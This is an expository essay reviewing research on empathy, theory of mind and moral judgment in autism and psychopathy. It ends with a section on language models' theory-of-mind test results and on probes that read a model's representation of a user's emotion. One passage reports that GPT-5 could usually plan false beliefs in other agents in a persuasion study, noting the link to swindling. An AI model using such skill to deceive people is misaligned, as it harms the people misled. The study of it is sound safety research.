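Leslie and colleagues deliberately avoided stories in which moral judgment depended on what someone meant to do. Such cases are common in everyday life. If a man shuts a door on his neighbour's hand, the neighbour's anger will depend on whether the man saw the hand.

Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, asked 13 autistic adults and 15 non-autistic adults to judge stories that varied both the person's belief and the outcome. In one story, a woman in a chemical factory puts white powder in a friend's coffee. She believes it is sugar, but it is poison and he dies. In other versions, she mistakes sugar for poison or is right about what the powder is. Participants rated how permissible the act was from 1 to 7.

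The autistic adults judged accidental harm more harshly than the comparison group did. The groups did not differ significantly on harmless acts, failed attempts to harm or intentional harm. The comparison group considered a failed attempt worse than an accident, while the autistic group did not reliably judge them differently. Yet in a separate test, the same autistic adults had answered questions about false beliefs about as well as others. They could work out that a woman thought the powder was sugar, but they seemed to give this belief less weight when judging her.

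The published test statistic implies a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations for accidents, but with so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9. The judgments also have no correct answers. Moran and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable to assume that white powder in an unfamiliar chemical factory is sugar. An autistic participant who thinks the woman should have checked may have considered her beliefs and decided that she was careless.

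If autistic people have difficulty taking intentions into account, this should affect their judgments of failed attempts to harm as well as accidents. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* proposes a model in which moral judgment combines an emotional reaction to harm, theory of mind and the ability to inhibit a first response. The model predicts that autistic people will have trouble taking both harmless and harmful intentions into account, but Moran and colleagues found a difference only for accidents. One explanation is that to excuse a fatal accident, people have to weigh the innocent belief against a strong reaction to the death. If so, autistic people's harsh judgments depend on their emotional response as well as on weak perspective-taking, and autistic people who felt little for the victim might be more forgiving.

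Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harm to be more permissible than other offenders did, which gives some support to this idea. Someone who barely reacts to the victim's death has less to overcome before excusing the person who accidentally caused it. Autism and psychopathy therefore seem to have opposite effects on how people judge accidents. However, the two studies were small and used different comparison groups, so they don't measure how far apart the two conditions are.

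Later research broadly agrees with Moran and colleagues about accidents. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* describes harsher judgment of accidents as the usual finding in autism, but cites one study that did not fit. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports that adolescents raised in institutions also condemned accidental harm more than others did, and that those with weaker theory of mind condemned it more. Finding this link in people without autism strengthens the case that perspective-taking matters, although growing up in an institution can affect many other abilities.

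Experiments that disrupt brain activity offer more direct evidence of cause. Moran and colleagues describe one in which researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain that is active when people think about others' beliefs. Participants then gave less weight to those beliefs in their moral judgments.

On the same stories that Moran and colleagues used, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex judged failed attempts to harm as permissible. Moran and colleagues think that these patients understood the harmful intention but did not respond to it emotionally, and call the contrast with autism a double dissociation. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the lesion study by Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues, in which patients with damage to this area did worst on cognitive empathy. The patients who judged the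 stories may have understood the intention less well than Moran and colleagues assume.

### Separating the components in the general population

Clinical groups may differ in several components of empathy at once, but large surveys of people without a diagnosis can show which component is associated with a particular judgment. Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave 1,339 people two dilemmas and the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. In one, they could save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person. In the other, they had to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path to save the five. About 62% would divert the trolley, but only 16% would push the man. The table leaves out 15 people who would push but not divert.

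| | Would push (213 people) | Would not push (1,111 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 20.5 | 24.4 |
| Perspective-taking | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Personal distress | 14.6 | 14.9 |

Only empathic concern differed significantly between people who would push and those who wouldn't. Gleichgerrcht and Young give the difference as 0.51 standard deviations, but this seems to come from a formula for groups of equal size. The averages and spreads they report imply about 0.69. Those who would push scored about the same as others on a questionnaire about everyday wrongs, such as breaking a minor promise, so a general failure to tell right from wrong doesn't explain their choice.

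The lack of a difference in perspective-taking is informative because the sample was large enough for the 95% confidence interval to rule out a deficit of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. But this applies only to self-reported perspective-taking.

In a second experiment with 896 people, Gleichgerrcht and Young used a dilemma about smothering a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing everyone in hiding. People who chose the sacrifice in both that dilemma and a less personal one again reported less concern than those who refused in both. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, a 2026 study, also found that people with more concern were less willing to sacrifice someone in personal dilemmas, but it found no such effect in impersonal ones.

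Sacrificial dilemmas don't show whether a person who would push the man lacks concern for him or has just as much concern for the five people on the track. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* argues that these dilemmas test willingness to harm someone for a greater good but ignore the other half of utilitarianism, which is equal concern for everyone. Empathic concern should make people less willing to harm someone and more concerned for everyone equally. On this view, Gleichgerrcht and Young's result shows that concern makes people reluctant to use someone as a means, not that utilitarians care less about human welfare.

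The link with concern may also explain why autistic adults' answers to such dilemmas vary. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (Patil and Silani, 2014) found that people with more alexithymia were more willing to sacrifice someone in personal dilemmas, and that lower concern accounted for this. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits* then reported that in autistic adults, alexithymic traits were linked to more willingness to sacrifice someone, through low concern, while autistic traits were linked to less, through high personal distress. These effects cancelled out, so the autistic group's answers looked typical even though its members may not have reached them in the typical way. *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults* (2012), by contrast, linked autistic adults' answers to reduced cognitive empathy.

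Killing one person to save five is an unusual problem, and a component of empathy that matters there may matter less to everyday judgments of fairness. In *Empathy and motivation for justice* (2016), Jean Decety and Keith Yoder asked 265 people how strongly they react to injustice and measured separate components of their empathy. People with more cognitive empathy or more concern were more sensitive to injustice towards others, but shared feeling was not linked to this sensitivity.

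This makes sense if people have to notice unfairness before they can object to it. A manager may give every late shift to the one employee who never complains. If she hides her frustration, her colleagues won't feel it, but they can work out that the arrangement is bad for her and care about that. But Decety and Yoder used only self-reports taken on one occasion, so people who like to think of themselves as fair may also have described themselves as understanding and kind.

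Sensitivity to injustice also seems to be more than a by-product of empathy. Nicolai, Hiemisch and Kleemann (2026), in *…And justice for all*, surveyed 327 people about justice, empathy and environmentally friendly behaviour. Sensitivity to injustice towards others was associated with more environmentally friendly behaviour, but none of the three measures of empathy was. Sensitivity to injustice does not always lead to good conduct, however. *Sympathy-Empathy and the Radicalization of Young People* describes perceived injustice as an important factor in the radicalisation of adolescents.

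### Kennett: conscience without empathy

Philosophers have used psychopathy and autism to argue about what morality requires. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people have a serious deficit in empathy, but many have a strong conscience. They want to do what is right, look for reasons and try to apply rules consistently. Kennett concluded that moral agency depends on this respect for reasons, which psychopathic people lack, and not on empathy.

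The biscuit story is the best experimental support for part of this view. Children with very poor theory of mind distinguished James's tears from those of a child whose hair had been pulled, which requires some grasp of who is entitled to what. But Leslie and colleagues count unconscious inference as "reasoning", so their result doesn't show the deliberate, principled thinking that Kennett has in mind.

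A larger problem is that people with poor theory of mind can still have other forms of empathy. Many autistic people respond to others' distress, and their conscience could have developed from this response, with reasoning added later. To show that reason alone can produce a conscience, Kennett would need autistic people who have a conscience but respond weakly to others' distress.

The other half of the argument fits the evidence poorly. If psychopathic people lacked respect for reasons, we might expect them to do badly on tests of moral reasoning, but the pooled correlation with psychopathy was only 0.10. Kennett could reply that such tests measure whether people recognise good reasons, while her claim is about whether those reasons motivate them.

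The moral reasoning Kennett describes also depends on information, including what other people believe. The autistic adults who condemned accidents may have cared about doing right as much as anyone else and still been unfair to the woman with the coffee, because they gave too little weight to her innocent belief. A person can be sincere and strict about morality and still judge others more harshly than they would with better perspective-taking.

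### Aaltola: the lack of affective empathy

In *Affective empathy as core moral agency* (2014), Elisa Aaltola replied that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. She argued that people with psychopathy are morally indifferent because they lack affective empathy, even though they can reason, and that autistic people can be moral agents because they have it.

The findings about harm support Aaltola most. People with more psychopathic traits gave harm less weight and were less troubled by the idea of frightening someone. *Conscience and its interrelated constituent aspects*, a study of 123 offenders and 158 other people, also found that conscience depended more on affective than on cognitive empathy. But that study counted guilt and shame as part of conscience, so people who feel little in general would score low on both conscience and affective empathy.

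"Affective empathy" is as ambiguous here as in the clinical studies. Concern predicted answers to the footbridge dilemma, but personal distress did not. In Decety and Yoder's survey, concern predicted sensitivity to injustice, but shared feeling did not. If Aaltola's claim is about resonance, these surveys count against it. If it is about concern, they support it, but the contrast with autism is then less clear, because autistic people also report lower concern on questionnaires.

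Aaltola's view also predicts a larger deficit in moral judgment than most studies have found. Offenders with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional violations about as well as other offenders. Aaltola can answer, as Kennett can, that moral agency involves more than giving the right verdict. Marshall and colleagues cite a team that used its own moral dilemmas and similarly concluded that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care. On that reading, affective empathy mainly affects whether people act on a moral judgment and has little effect on the judgment itself.

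### Prinz: emotion without empathy

Jesse Prinz argued in *Is empathy necessary for morality?* (2011) that moral judgments consist of emotions such as anger, guilt and disgust, and that people can have these emotions without empathy, by which he meant sharing another person's feelings. For example, a woman who learns that a company has evaded its taxes may be furious, though there is no particular victim whose feelings she could share. According to Prinz, psychopathy doesn't refute this, because it involves shallow emotion of many kinds and not just a lack of empathy.

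His claim that moral judgment doesn't need resonance has held up well. It fits the surveys and the biscuit story, in which both groups of children saw that someone was crying and blamed nobody. People with more psychopathic traits also tend to give less weight to purity and authority, whose violations often have no victim, as we would expect if the emotional deficit is broader than empathy. Resonance could still matter in childhood, when people first learn to associate harm with something bad, but none of these studies followed children over time to test this.

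Prinz's positive claim, that moral judgment needs emotion, is harder to reconcile with psychopathy. If offenders with shallow emotions judge most acts much as others do, emotion seems to contribute little to moral judgment. Prinz's best defence is Levy's suggestion that these offenders have learned which acts people call wrong without believing it themselves. Levy therefore predicts that people with psychopathy will deny that some moral rules bind them if they are asked the right questions and have no reason to make a good impression.

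The experiment on personal and social standards comes closest to testing this, and its mixed result suggests that Levy is at least partly right about people with psychopathic traits in the community. To test this in offenders, researchers would have to ask participants what they themselves think, as Blair did, and guard against faked moral answers, as Aharoni and colleagues did. If offenders with the shallowest emotions still said that hair-pulling is wrong even if the teacher allows it, and had nothing to gain by saying so, it would be hard to argue that moral judgment consists of emotion.

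## Which component concern and helping depend on

People can know that something is wrong without being moved to do anything about it. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* compared moral judgment with behaviour in the same people and found that those who blamed others for harm they were willing to do themselves also made less effort to earn money for a stranger. A harsh moral judgment is therefore weak evidence of concern. Offenders with high psychopathy scores judge most acts much as other offenders do, so their indifference to victims may show more clearly in their behaviour than in their judgments.

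### Leaving or helping

Someone may comfort a crying stranger because he feels sorry for her or because the crying upsets him, so helping doesn't prove concern. Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) summarises his empathy-altruism hypothesis, which is that empathic concern makes people want to help for the other person's sake. He tested this by giving people a chance to leave. Leaving ends personal distress but doesn't help the person in trouble, so someone who feels concern still has a reason to help.

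In 1981 Batson and colleagues had 44 women watch a student called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks, though she was acting on videotape. After two of ten rounds she seemed to be suffering, and said that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made her sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place. If they refused, half the women could leave and the others would have to watch the remaining rounds. To vary concern, the researchers made Elaine's interests and values seem either similar to the participant's own or different. These are the percentages who offered to take the shocks.

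| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Women who thought Elaine was different from them helped mainly when they would otherwise have to watch, as we would expect if they wanted to end their own discomfort. Those who thought she was similar helped even when they could leave. Among the women who could leave, 2 of the 11 who thought Elaine was different helped, compared with 10 of the 11 who thought she was similar. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002).

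Similarity might affect helping in other ways, so in a second experiment, with 48 women, the researchers kept Elaine the same and changed how participants interpreted their own feelings. Each woman took a pill that did nothing. Women who were told it caused uneasiness could blame the pill for any unease and take the rest of their reaction to be concern for Elaine. Women who were told it caused warm feelings would see their reaction to Elaine as distress. Among those who could leave, 83% of the women led to see their reaction as concern helped, compared with 33% of those led to see it as distress. Among those who had to keep watching, the figures were 58% and 75%.

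A woman who leaves while Elaine is still receiving shocks may feel guilty afterward, so being able to leave does not remove every selfish reason to help. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) reviewed tests of this and other selfish explanations and concluded that people have both altruistic and selfish motives. Cialdini and colleagues (1997) disagreed, arguing that people help those they feel at one with and that concern is mostly a sign of this closeness. If another person feels like part of oneself, helping them is arguably not selfless. But Cialdini's participants only imagined helping someone, and neither side thinks that the helpers who could have left were just trying to end their own discomfort.

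### Paying to spare someone pain

Batson's participants made one choice each, whereas those in *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2015) made 20, with their own money at stake. They started with £20 and could keep up to £1 of it on each trial, but the more they kept, the stronger the shock to someone they had just met. Giving up the whole pound prevented the shock. Participants then watched a prerecorded video of the person's reaction and rated their own distress. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the remaining money into as much as £200.

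The 17 participants in the analysis kept £12.71 on average. Those who scored higher for concern on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index gave up more money (r = 0.53), but personal distress on the same questionnaire had little relation to giving (r = 0.16). FeldmanHall and colleagues concluded that concern motivates costly help but a general tendency to personal distress does not.

The sample is too small to support the second half of that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.81 for concern and from −0.35 to 0.59 for distress. The two correlations differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, using the test applied earlier to Lockwood's correlations. The correlation for concern is probably also an overestimate. In *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, 89 people saw someone treat another player unfairly and could give the victim some of their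 own money. Concern predicted how much they gave, but the correlation was only 0.24. It did not predict how much they spent on punishing the offender (r = 0.00).

In the shock experiment, participants also chose weaker shocks on the trial after one they found more distressing. This resembles the behaviour of the women in Batson's study who had to keep watching, because sparing the other person was also a way to avoid another unpleasant video. FeldmanHall's participants could leave without losing their hourly pay, but leaving presumably meant giving up the chance of winning more. Personal distress can therefore lead people to help, as long as helping is the easiest way to end the distress.

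### Caring without sharing

Many researchers think that concern develops from resonance, and that people would not care about others' pain if they never felt any of it.

Jordan, Amir and Bloom (2016), in *Are empathy and concern psychologically distinct?*, tested whether feeling what others feel is separate from being concerned for them. They wrote new questionnaire scales for shared feeling and compared them with a measure of concern. In a series of analyses, answers about the two formed separate groups. When people had the chance to cooperate or be generous, concern predicted kinder behaviour, while shared feeling either did not predict behaviour or predicted less kindness.

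The shared-feeling score may wrongly combine catching pleasant emotions with catching unpleasant ones. Murphy, Costello and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Is Empathic Contagion Helpful or Harmful?*, gave the new scales to 389 adults and found that the items did not group together as Jordan and colleagues had reported. People who caught others' pleasant emotions were also more caring and much less mean. Catching unpleasant emotions was unrelated to caring but was associated with emotional distress and features of personality disorders. Averaging the two could hide the link between caring and catching pleasant emotions. For responses to suffering, though, the findings support Jordan and colleagues, since people who easily catch others' misery seem no more caring than anyone else.

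Two brain-imaging studies suggest a larger role for resonance. Mirror-pain synaesthetes report feeling pain in their own bodies when they see someone else hurt. Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, let synaesthetes and non-synaesthetes pay to reduce the shocks another person received. The synaesthetes increased their donations more steeply than the others as the pain they saw became more intense. Feeling some of the pain may have made the difference between mild and severe shocks more vivid to them. If so, resonance helped them judge how much help the person needed, even if they would have cared without it.

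O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, studied people who had made a major sacrifice for a stranger. Their brain responses to their own distress and to someone else's were more alike than those of other people. The comparison can't show whether this resonance led them to make the sacrifice, or whether people who care a lot about strangers pay closer attention to strangers' pain and so respond more strongly.

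Concern can evidently vary independently of resonance, and someone can feel concern in a particular case without sharing the other person's emotion. It is harder to tell whether someone who had never shared anyone's feelings could develop concern. The participants in these studies presumably had ordinary childhoods around other people who expressed emotion, and resonance may have helped them learn to care. Findings on psychopathy do not settle this, because people with high psychopathy scores tend to report both less concern and less resonance.

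### Whether empathy restrains harm

People with less empathy are only slightly more aggressive on average, which is weak support for the idea that feeling other people's pain stops us from hurting them. Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014), in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, pooled 106 results from adults in the community, students and offenders. They found a correlation of −0.11, which means that empathy and aggression shared about 1% of their variation.

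| Type of aggression | Pooled correlation with empathy |
|---|---|
| Verbal | −0.20 |
| Physical | −0.12 |
| Sexual | −0.09 |

The link is weakest for the two types that cause the most bodily harm. Many treatment programmes for violent offenders try to increase empathy, but on these figures even a large increase might do little to reduce violence.

Imprecise questionnaires explain only a little of the correlation's weakness. If the measures of empathy and aggression each had a reliability of 0.75, meaning that a quarter of the variation in scores was random error, the true correlation would be about −0.11/0.75 ≈ −0.15. A more serious limitation is that most studies used the same few self-report questionnaires, which rarely isolate resonance. Shared feeling can also lead to aggression; for example, a woman who feels her brother's humiliation may attack the man who humiliated him.

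This result is less of a problem for Blair's model than for the popular belief that empathy prevents violence. Someone who acquired an aversion in childhood to hitting people may hold back as an adult without feeling anything for the possible victim at the time, and may score low on a questionnaire about sharing feelings. But the model implies that people who never acquired this aversion should be more violent. To test this, researchers would need to measure young children's responses to distress and follow the children for years.

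Evidence on criminal offending fits even less well with the view that resonance restrains people. *The relation between empathy and offending*, by van Langen, Wissink and colleagues, pooled 38 studies with 6,631 participants. Offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than non-offenders in cognitive empathy, but only 0.19 lower in affective empathy. Campos and colleagues found a similar pattern in antisocial groups. These findings don't show that poor perspective-taking causes crime, because poor education or low intelligence could contribute to both offending and low cognitive empathy scores. The size of the difference also depended on which questionnaire or test the researchers used.

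Among children, the link between bullying and empathy depends on how empathy is measured. Research covering 128 studies and more than 187,000 children and adolescents separates questionnaires about cognitive and affective empathy from tests of theory of mind. Children who bully or join in report somewhat less empathy of both kinds (correlations of −0.11 to −0.22), but do no worse on the tests. Children who defend victims score higher on all the measures. Understanding other people therefore seems to matter more for whether a child defends a victim than for whether a child bullies.

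### Effort for a stranger

Most everyday help requires making an effort rather than giving up money or enduring pain. In 2017 Patricia Lockwood, who had led *Dissecting empathy*, and her colleagues tested how much effort people would make for someone else. Participants could rest for a small reward or squeeze a handgrip hard for a larger one. On some trials they kept the reward, and on others it went to a stranger. People were less willing to make a large effort for the stranger than for themselves, and when they did choose to help, they squeezed less hard than they did for themselves. Those who were least willing to work for the stranger tended to have more psychopathic traits.

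The researchers described these choices with an equation in which effort reduces the value of a reward:

value of working = R − kE²

R is the reward, E is the level of effort and k is how strongly effort puts a person off. Suppose resting earns 1 point and an effort of level 5 earns 5 points, so working gains 4 extra points. If a woman's k is 0.1 when she works for herself, she loses 0.1 × 5² = 2.5 to effort, which is less than the 4 she gains, so she works. If her k is 0.2 when she works for a stranger, she would lose 5, so she rests.

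A higher k for strangers could mean that she dislikes effort more when it benefits them, but it could equally mean that she cares less about their reward. If a stranger's point is worth only w of her own points, she works when w(R − 1) > kE², which is the same as R − 1 > (k/w)E². Halving w therefore affects her choices in the same way as doubling k. Since a squeeze should hurt no more when someone else gets the money, a low w is the more natural explanation in the case of psychopathic traits. *A cost-benefit framework for prosocial motivation* links psychopathy, alexithymia and apathy to less helping, but says it is still unclear how such traits change the way people weigh costs and benefits.

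*Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* examined which traits are associated with working for others and with avoiding harm to them. High empathic concern and low emotional apathy (not feeling much about anything) were the strongest predictors of helping across both tasks. People who scored higher on perspective-taking also helped more. Among the psychiatric traits, only the affective part of psychopathy still predicted less help after the researchers controlled for overlap between the traits. The callous, unemotional side of psychopathy therefore seems to matter more to helping than impulsivity or rule-breaking. The link with emotional apathy also suggests that some unhelpful people are unmoved by most things, not just by other people.

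People may also care more about a stranger's pain than a stranger's earnings. In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, participants worked as hard to reduce a stranger's pain as to reduce their own. Lockwood's results may therefore reflect how little a stranger's small winnings matter to most people. If Blair is right about psychopathy, psychopathic traits should make a bigger difference when the stranger is in pain.

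### Giving when nobody is watching

People often give more when someone can see them. Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011), in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, asked autistic and non-autistic adults to donate alone and in front of an observer. The observer affected the non-autistic adults' donations but not the autistic adults'. Both groups did better on an attention task when someone watched, so the autistic adults had noticed the observer.

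Someone may know that a donation would impress an observer and not care, so Izuma and colleagues went too far in concluding that autistic people lack the ability to take into account what others think of them. A Caltech article on the study likewise calls this kind of thinking "completely lacking" in autism. In *Reputation management* (2013), 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults also gave money alone and while observed. For half of them, the observer would later have a chance to give money back, so they could benefit from making a good impression. The study concluded that autistic adults can manage their reputation but are less inclined to. In psychopathy, the habit of taking others' perspectives also seems weaker than the ability.

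The results for children are less clear. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, being watched had no significant effect on 33 non-autistic children, but it affected 33 autistic children in the opposite direction from the usual one. The difference between the groups was not significant, so this is weak evidence, though it is hard to reconcile with a general insensitivity to being watched. Anxiety may play a part, since according to *Audience effects*, around 30% of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people react more strongly to an audience.

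These experiments are better evidence about motives for giving than about concern. A donation that stays the same whether or not anyone is watching is unlikely to be for show, but it could come from either concern or a rule about how much one ought to give.

### Refusing money for a bad cause

In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Hu, Pereira and colleagues gave 20 autistic and 28 non-autistic people in Brazil, mostly teenagers and young adults, two kinds of offer. In one, participants could lose 1 to 8 reais so that a children's charity would receive 4 to 32. In the other, they could gain 1 to 8 reais, but an organisation that exterminates street animals would also receive money. One randomly chosen decision would be carried out.

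The autistic and non-autistic participants did not differ significantly in how often they gave to the charity, and the autistic participants accepted about 60% of the offers that benefited it. They refused more than 85% of the offers that benefited the bad cause, significantly more than the non-autistic participants did. The gap was widest in private, where the autistic participants' odds of refusing were about 64 times higher, though that estimate is extremely imprecise (95% confidence interval about 3 to 1,300). As in Izuma's study, only the non-autistic participants behaved better when someone was watching.

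A stronger dislike of the organisation does not explain the difference, since both groups gave it almost the lowest possible rating. Hu and colleagues modelled the value of each offer from the bad cause as

value = α × own gain + β × organisation's gain

and estimated α and β from people's choices. In private, these were the average weights.

| | Own gain (α) | Organisation's gain (β) |
|---|---|---|
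| Non-autistic participants | 0.90 | −4.87 |
| Autistic participants | −9.27 | −11.52 |

On these figures, the autistic participants found an offer less attractive the more money it would bring them. Hu and colleagues suggest that these participants judged the bad consequences more severely and applied a rule against serving an immoral cause.

The two parts of this explanation are hard to separate with this model. A participant who refuses every offer because "I don't take money from people who kill dogs" is ignoring the amounts. The equation has no constant term for such a rule, so it can reproduce the refusals only by giving the amounts large negative weights. Such weights might mean that a participant found each extra real more objectionable, or that the participant ignored the amounts.

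Hu and colleagues also consider whether the refusals reflect behavioural rigidity, a diagnostic feature of autism. They doubt it, because the autistic participants were more flexible about the charity. But a person can follow a strict rule about one kind of offer and still be flexible about the other. Most people think it is always wrong to help a cruel organisation, but few think they must accept every request for a donation. A participant who carefully followed both principles would behave much as the autistic group did.

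Giving up tainted money shows that a moral consideration can outweigh self-interest, although the largest sum was worth less than two dollars. It doesn't show whether participants were thinking of the dogs or of the rule. Kennett would count either as evidence of conscience, but only thinking of the dogs is concern. An experiment could distinguish the two by varying how many animals an offer would harm while keeping the organisation the same. Refusals should become more common as the number rises if people care about the animals, but not if they are following a rule that ignores the number.

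### What perspective-taking adds

Perspective-taking most obviously helps people work out what kind of help someone needs. Someone who loves surprises may throw a surprise party for a grieving friend who wants to be left alone. The host cares a great deal, but the friend would have been better off with a less caring neighbour who guessed that she wanted to be alone.

Perspective-taking can also affect whether people help. In 1982 Miho Toi and Batson played 84 students a recording of Carol, a classmate who had broken both legs and needed lecture notes. They told some students to imagine how Carol felt and others to concentrate on the information in the recording. Among students who expected never to meet Carol, 71% of those who imagined her feelings offered to help, compared with 33% of the others. Among those who expected her back in their class soon, the figures were 81% and 76%. Imagining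 her feelings made more difference when refusing was easy, as it would if it increased their concern for her.

The instruction to concentrate on information may explain more of this gap than the instruction to imagine feelings. In 2020, William McAuliffe and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind and found that, compared with no instruction, telling people to stay objective lowered their concern, while telling them to imagine someone's feelings raised it little, if at all. Most people apparently consider a suffering person's feelings without being told to. If people with psychopathic traits do this less without prompting, they may not feel concern in some situations where most people would.

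Perspective-taking may matter more when the person in need is present. In *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness*, people with more concern donated more to Doctors Without Borders, but both concern and perspective-taking predicted how willing they were to help someone they had just met. This may be because a charity has already worked out what its patients need, whereas a new acquaintance may need help without asking for it.

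Concern may also improve emotion recognition, since people who care about others may pay more attention to what they feel. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Two facets of affective empathy*, found that more concerned people recognised emotions better, while more easily distressed people did worse. A person preoccupied with their own discomfort may have little attention left for someone else's face. High personal distress could therefore make an autistic person less helpful, both by making them want to leave and by making it harder to see what is needed.

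Without concern, perspective-taking gives people no particular reason to help. Boys who bully do as well as other children on theory-of-mind tests, and a boy who knows that a classmate is ashamed of his stammer can use that knowledge to protect him or to make the class laugh at him.

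## Where language models fall

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a vast amount of human writing. Companies then train it further to reply as a helpful assistant. It has no body and no childhood, and nobody has established that it feels anything. But it can take many of the tests that people take, and it answers upset users in words that sound caring. It may have something like the skill of the boy who understands his classmate's shame, but that would not establish whether anything in it functions as concern.

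### Theory of mind in stories and games

By the end of 2023, the best language models did about as well as adults on some theory-of-mind stories. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) report two OpenAI models' November 2023 results on three story tests from autism research. GPT-4, the stronger model, came close to human accuracy on faux pas stories and outscored people with autistic traits on them. It matched non-autistic adults on the second test and beat them on the third.

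Other results from that period were worse. In one study that Holl-Etten and colleagues describe, GPT-4 scored about 60% on a children's faux pas test, compared with about 90% for people. It tended to recognise that a remark might offend someone but not infer whether the speaker realised this. Dolan and Fullam found that psychopathic offenders made a similar mistake, which the researchers attributed to indifference. That explanation hardly fits a program trained to answer every question, so the same wrong answer can have unrelated causes.

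High scores on published tests are weak evidence if the tests were in a model's training data. That data probably included many versions of the Sally-Anne story, from which a model could learn that the answer is the place where the object used to be. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes this objection and a more basic challenge by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who made small changes to such stories in 2023. If the marble moves to a glass box, for instance, Sally can see it when she comes back. A model that still answers that she will look in the basket is repeating the familiar story instead of working out what she knows.

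*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which many freely available models failed after trivial changes of this kind. The same work distinguishes "literal" theory of mind (predicting behaviour from the beliefs in a story) from "functional" theory of mind (adapting to a partner). Most tests measure only the literal kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that passing a test designed for people does not establish that a model has the competence the test measures in people. Even in people, scores on different theory-of-mind tests barely correlate.

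Two experiments from 2026 came closer to testing functional theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task. They told a model what Sally should end up believing, and it had to produce that belief by moving objects and directing characters in and out of rooms. To make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, the model has to send her out before moving the marble. Harder tasks involved beliefs about beliefs, or up to three goals at once.

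OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. However, its success varied more than theirs with the setting, such as a hotel or a military base. The setting doesn't affect who saw what, so GPT-5 still seems to depend partly on surface patterns.

Both the models and the people were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this encouraging for safety, but it is weak evidence of honesty, because creating a false belief is harder. The player has to control what a character doesn't see. GPT-5 still managed it in most cases, and swindling depends largely on planning what someone else will wrongly believe.

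*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must choose the same word without communicating. For example, one player might play a baker and the other a potter, with the words "flour", "clay", "oven" and "time" to choose from. The best choice depends on what each player knows.

| What the players know | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | oven | It suits both of them |
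| Only the baker knows the other's profession | clay | The potter can't look for a word that suits a baker |
| Neither knows the other's profession | time | It has no link to either profession |

The instructions told both players who knew what. Players choosing at random would both pick the best word in one game out of 16. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in nearly every game of the first two kinds. In the second kind, most of the other 13 models succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time, often because the baker chose "flour" or "oven". When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed unless the instructions told them to think about their partner's knowledge. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that reminder. This reliance on a reminder resembles the gap between ability and habit in psychopathy.

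Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have given it an advantage when the best choice was the word it associated with both professions. This matters less in the second kind of game, where the answer is the potter's most obvious word.

Memorised stories can't easily explain success in these games or in Slater's tasks, and companies have released stronger models since. The weaker models' failures are more basic than any in the psychopathy studies. A baker who picks "flour" treats private knowledge as shared, much as a three-year-old does in the Sally-Anne task. But neither experiment tested whether a model can follow a real person's thoughts through a long conversation.

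### How a probe reads a user's emotion

User modeling is a model's inference of what the person it is talking to knows, wants or feels. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) cites research that found internal representations of a user's age, gender and socioeconomic status. Altering these representations changed the model's behaviour. For example, a model that took a user to be poor might suggest buses instead of flights, even if the user had never mentioned money.

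Researchers often find such representations with a probe. As a model processes text, it converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer of the network. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to recover one fact from these numbers. For an emotion e, it calculates

score(e) = w(e) · h + b(e)

where h is the list of activations, w(e) is a list of weights and b(e) is a constant. The dot means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The emotion with the highest score is the probe's answer.

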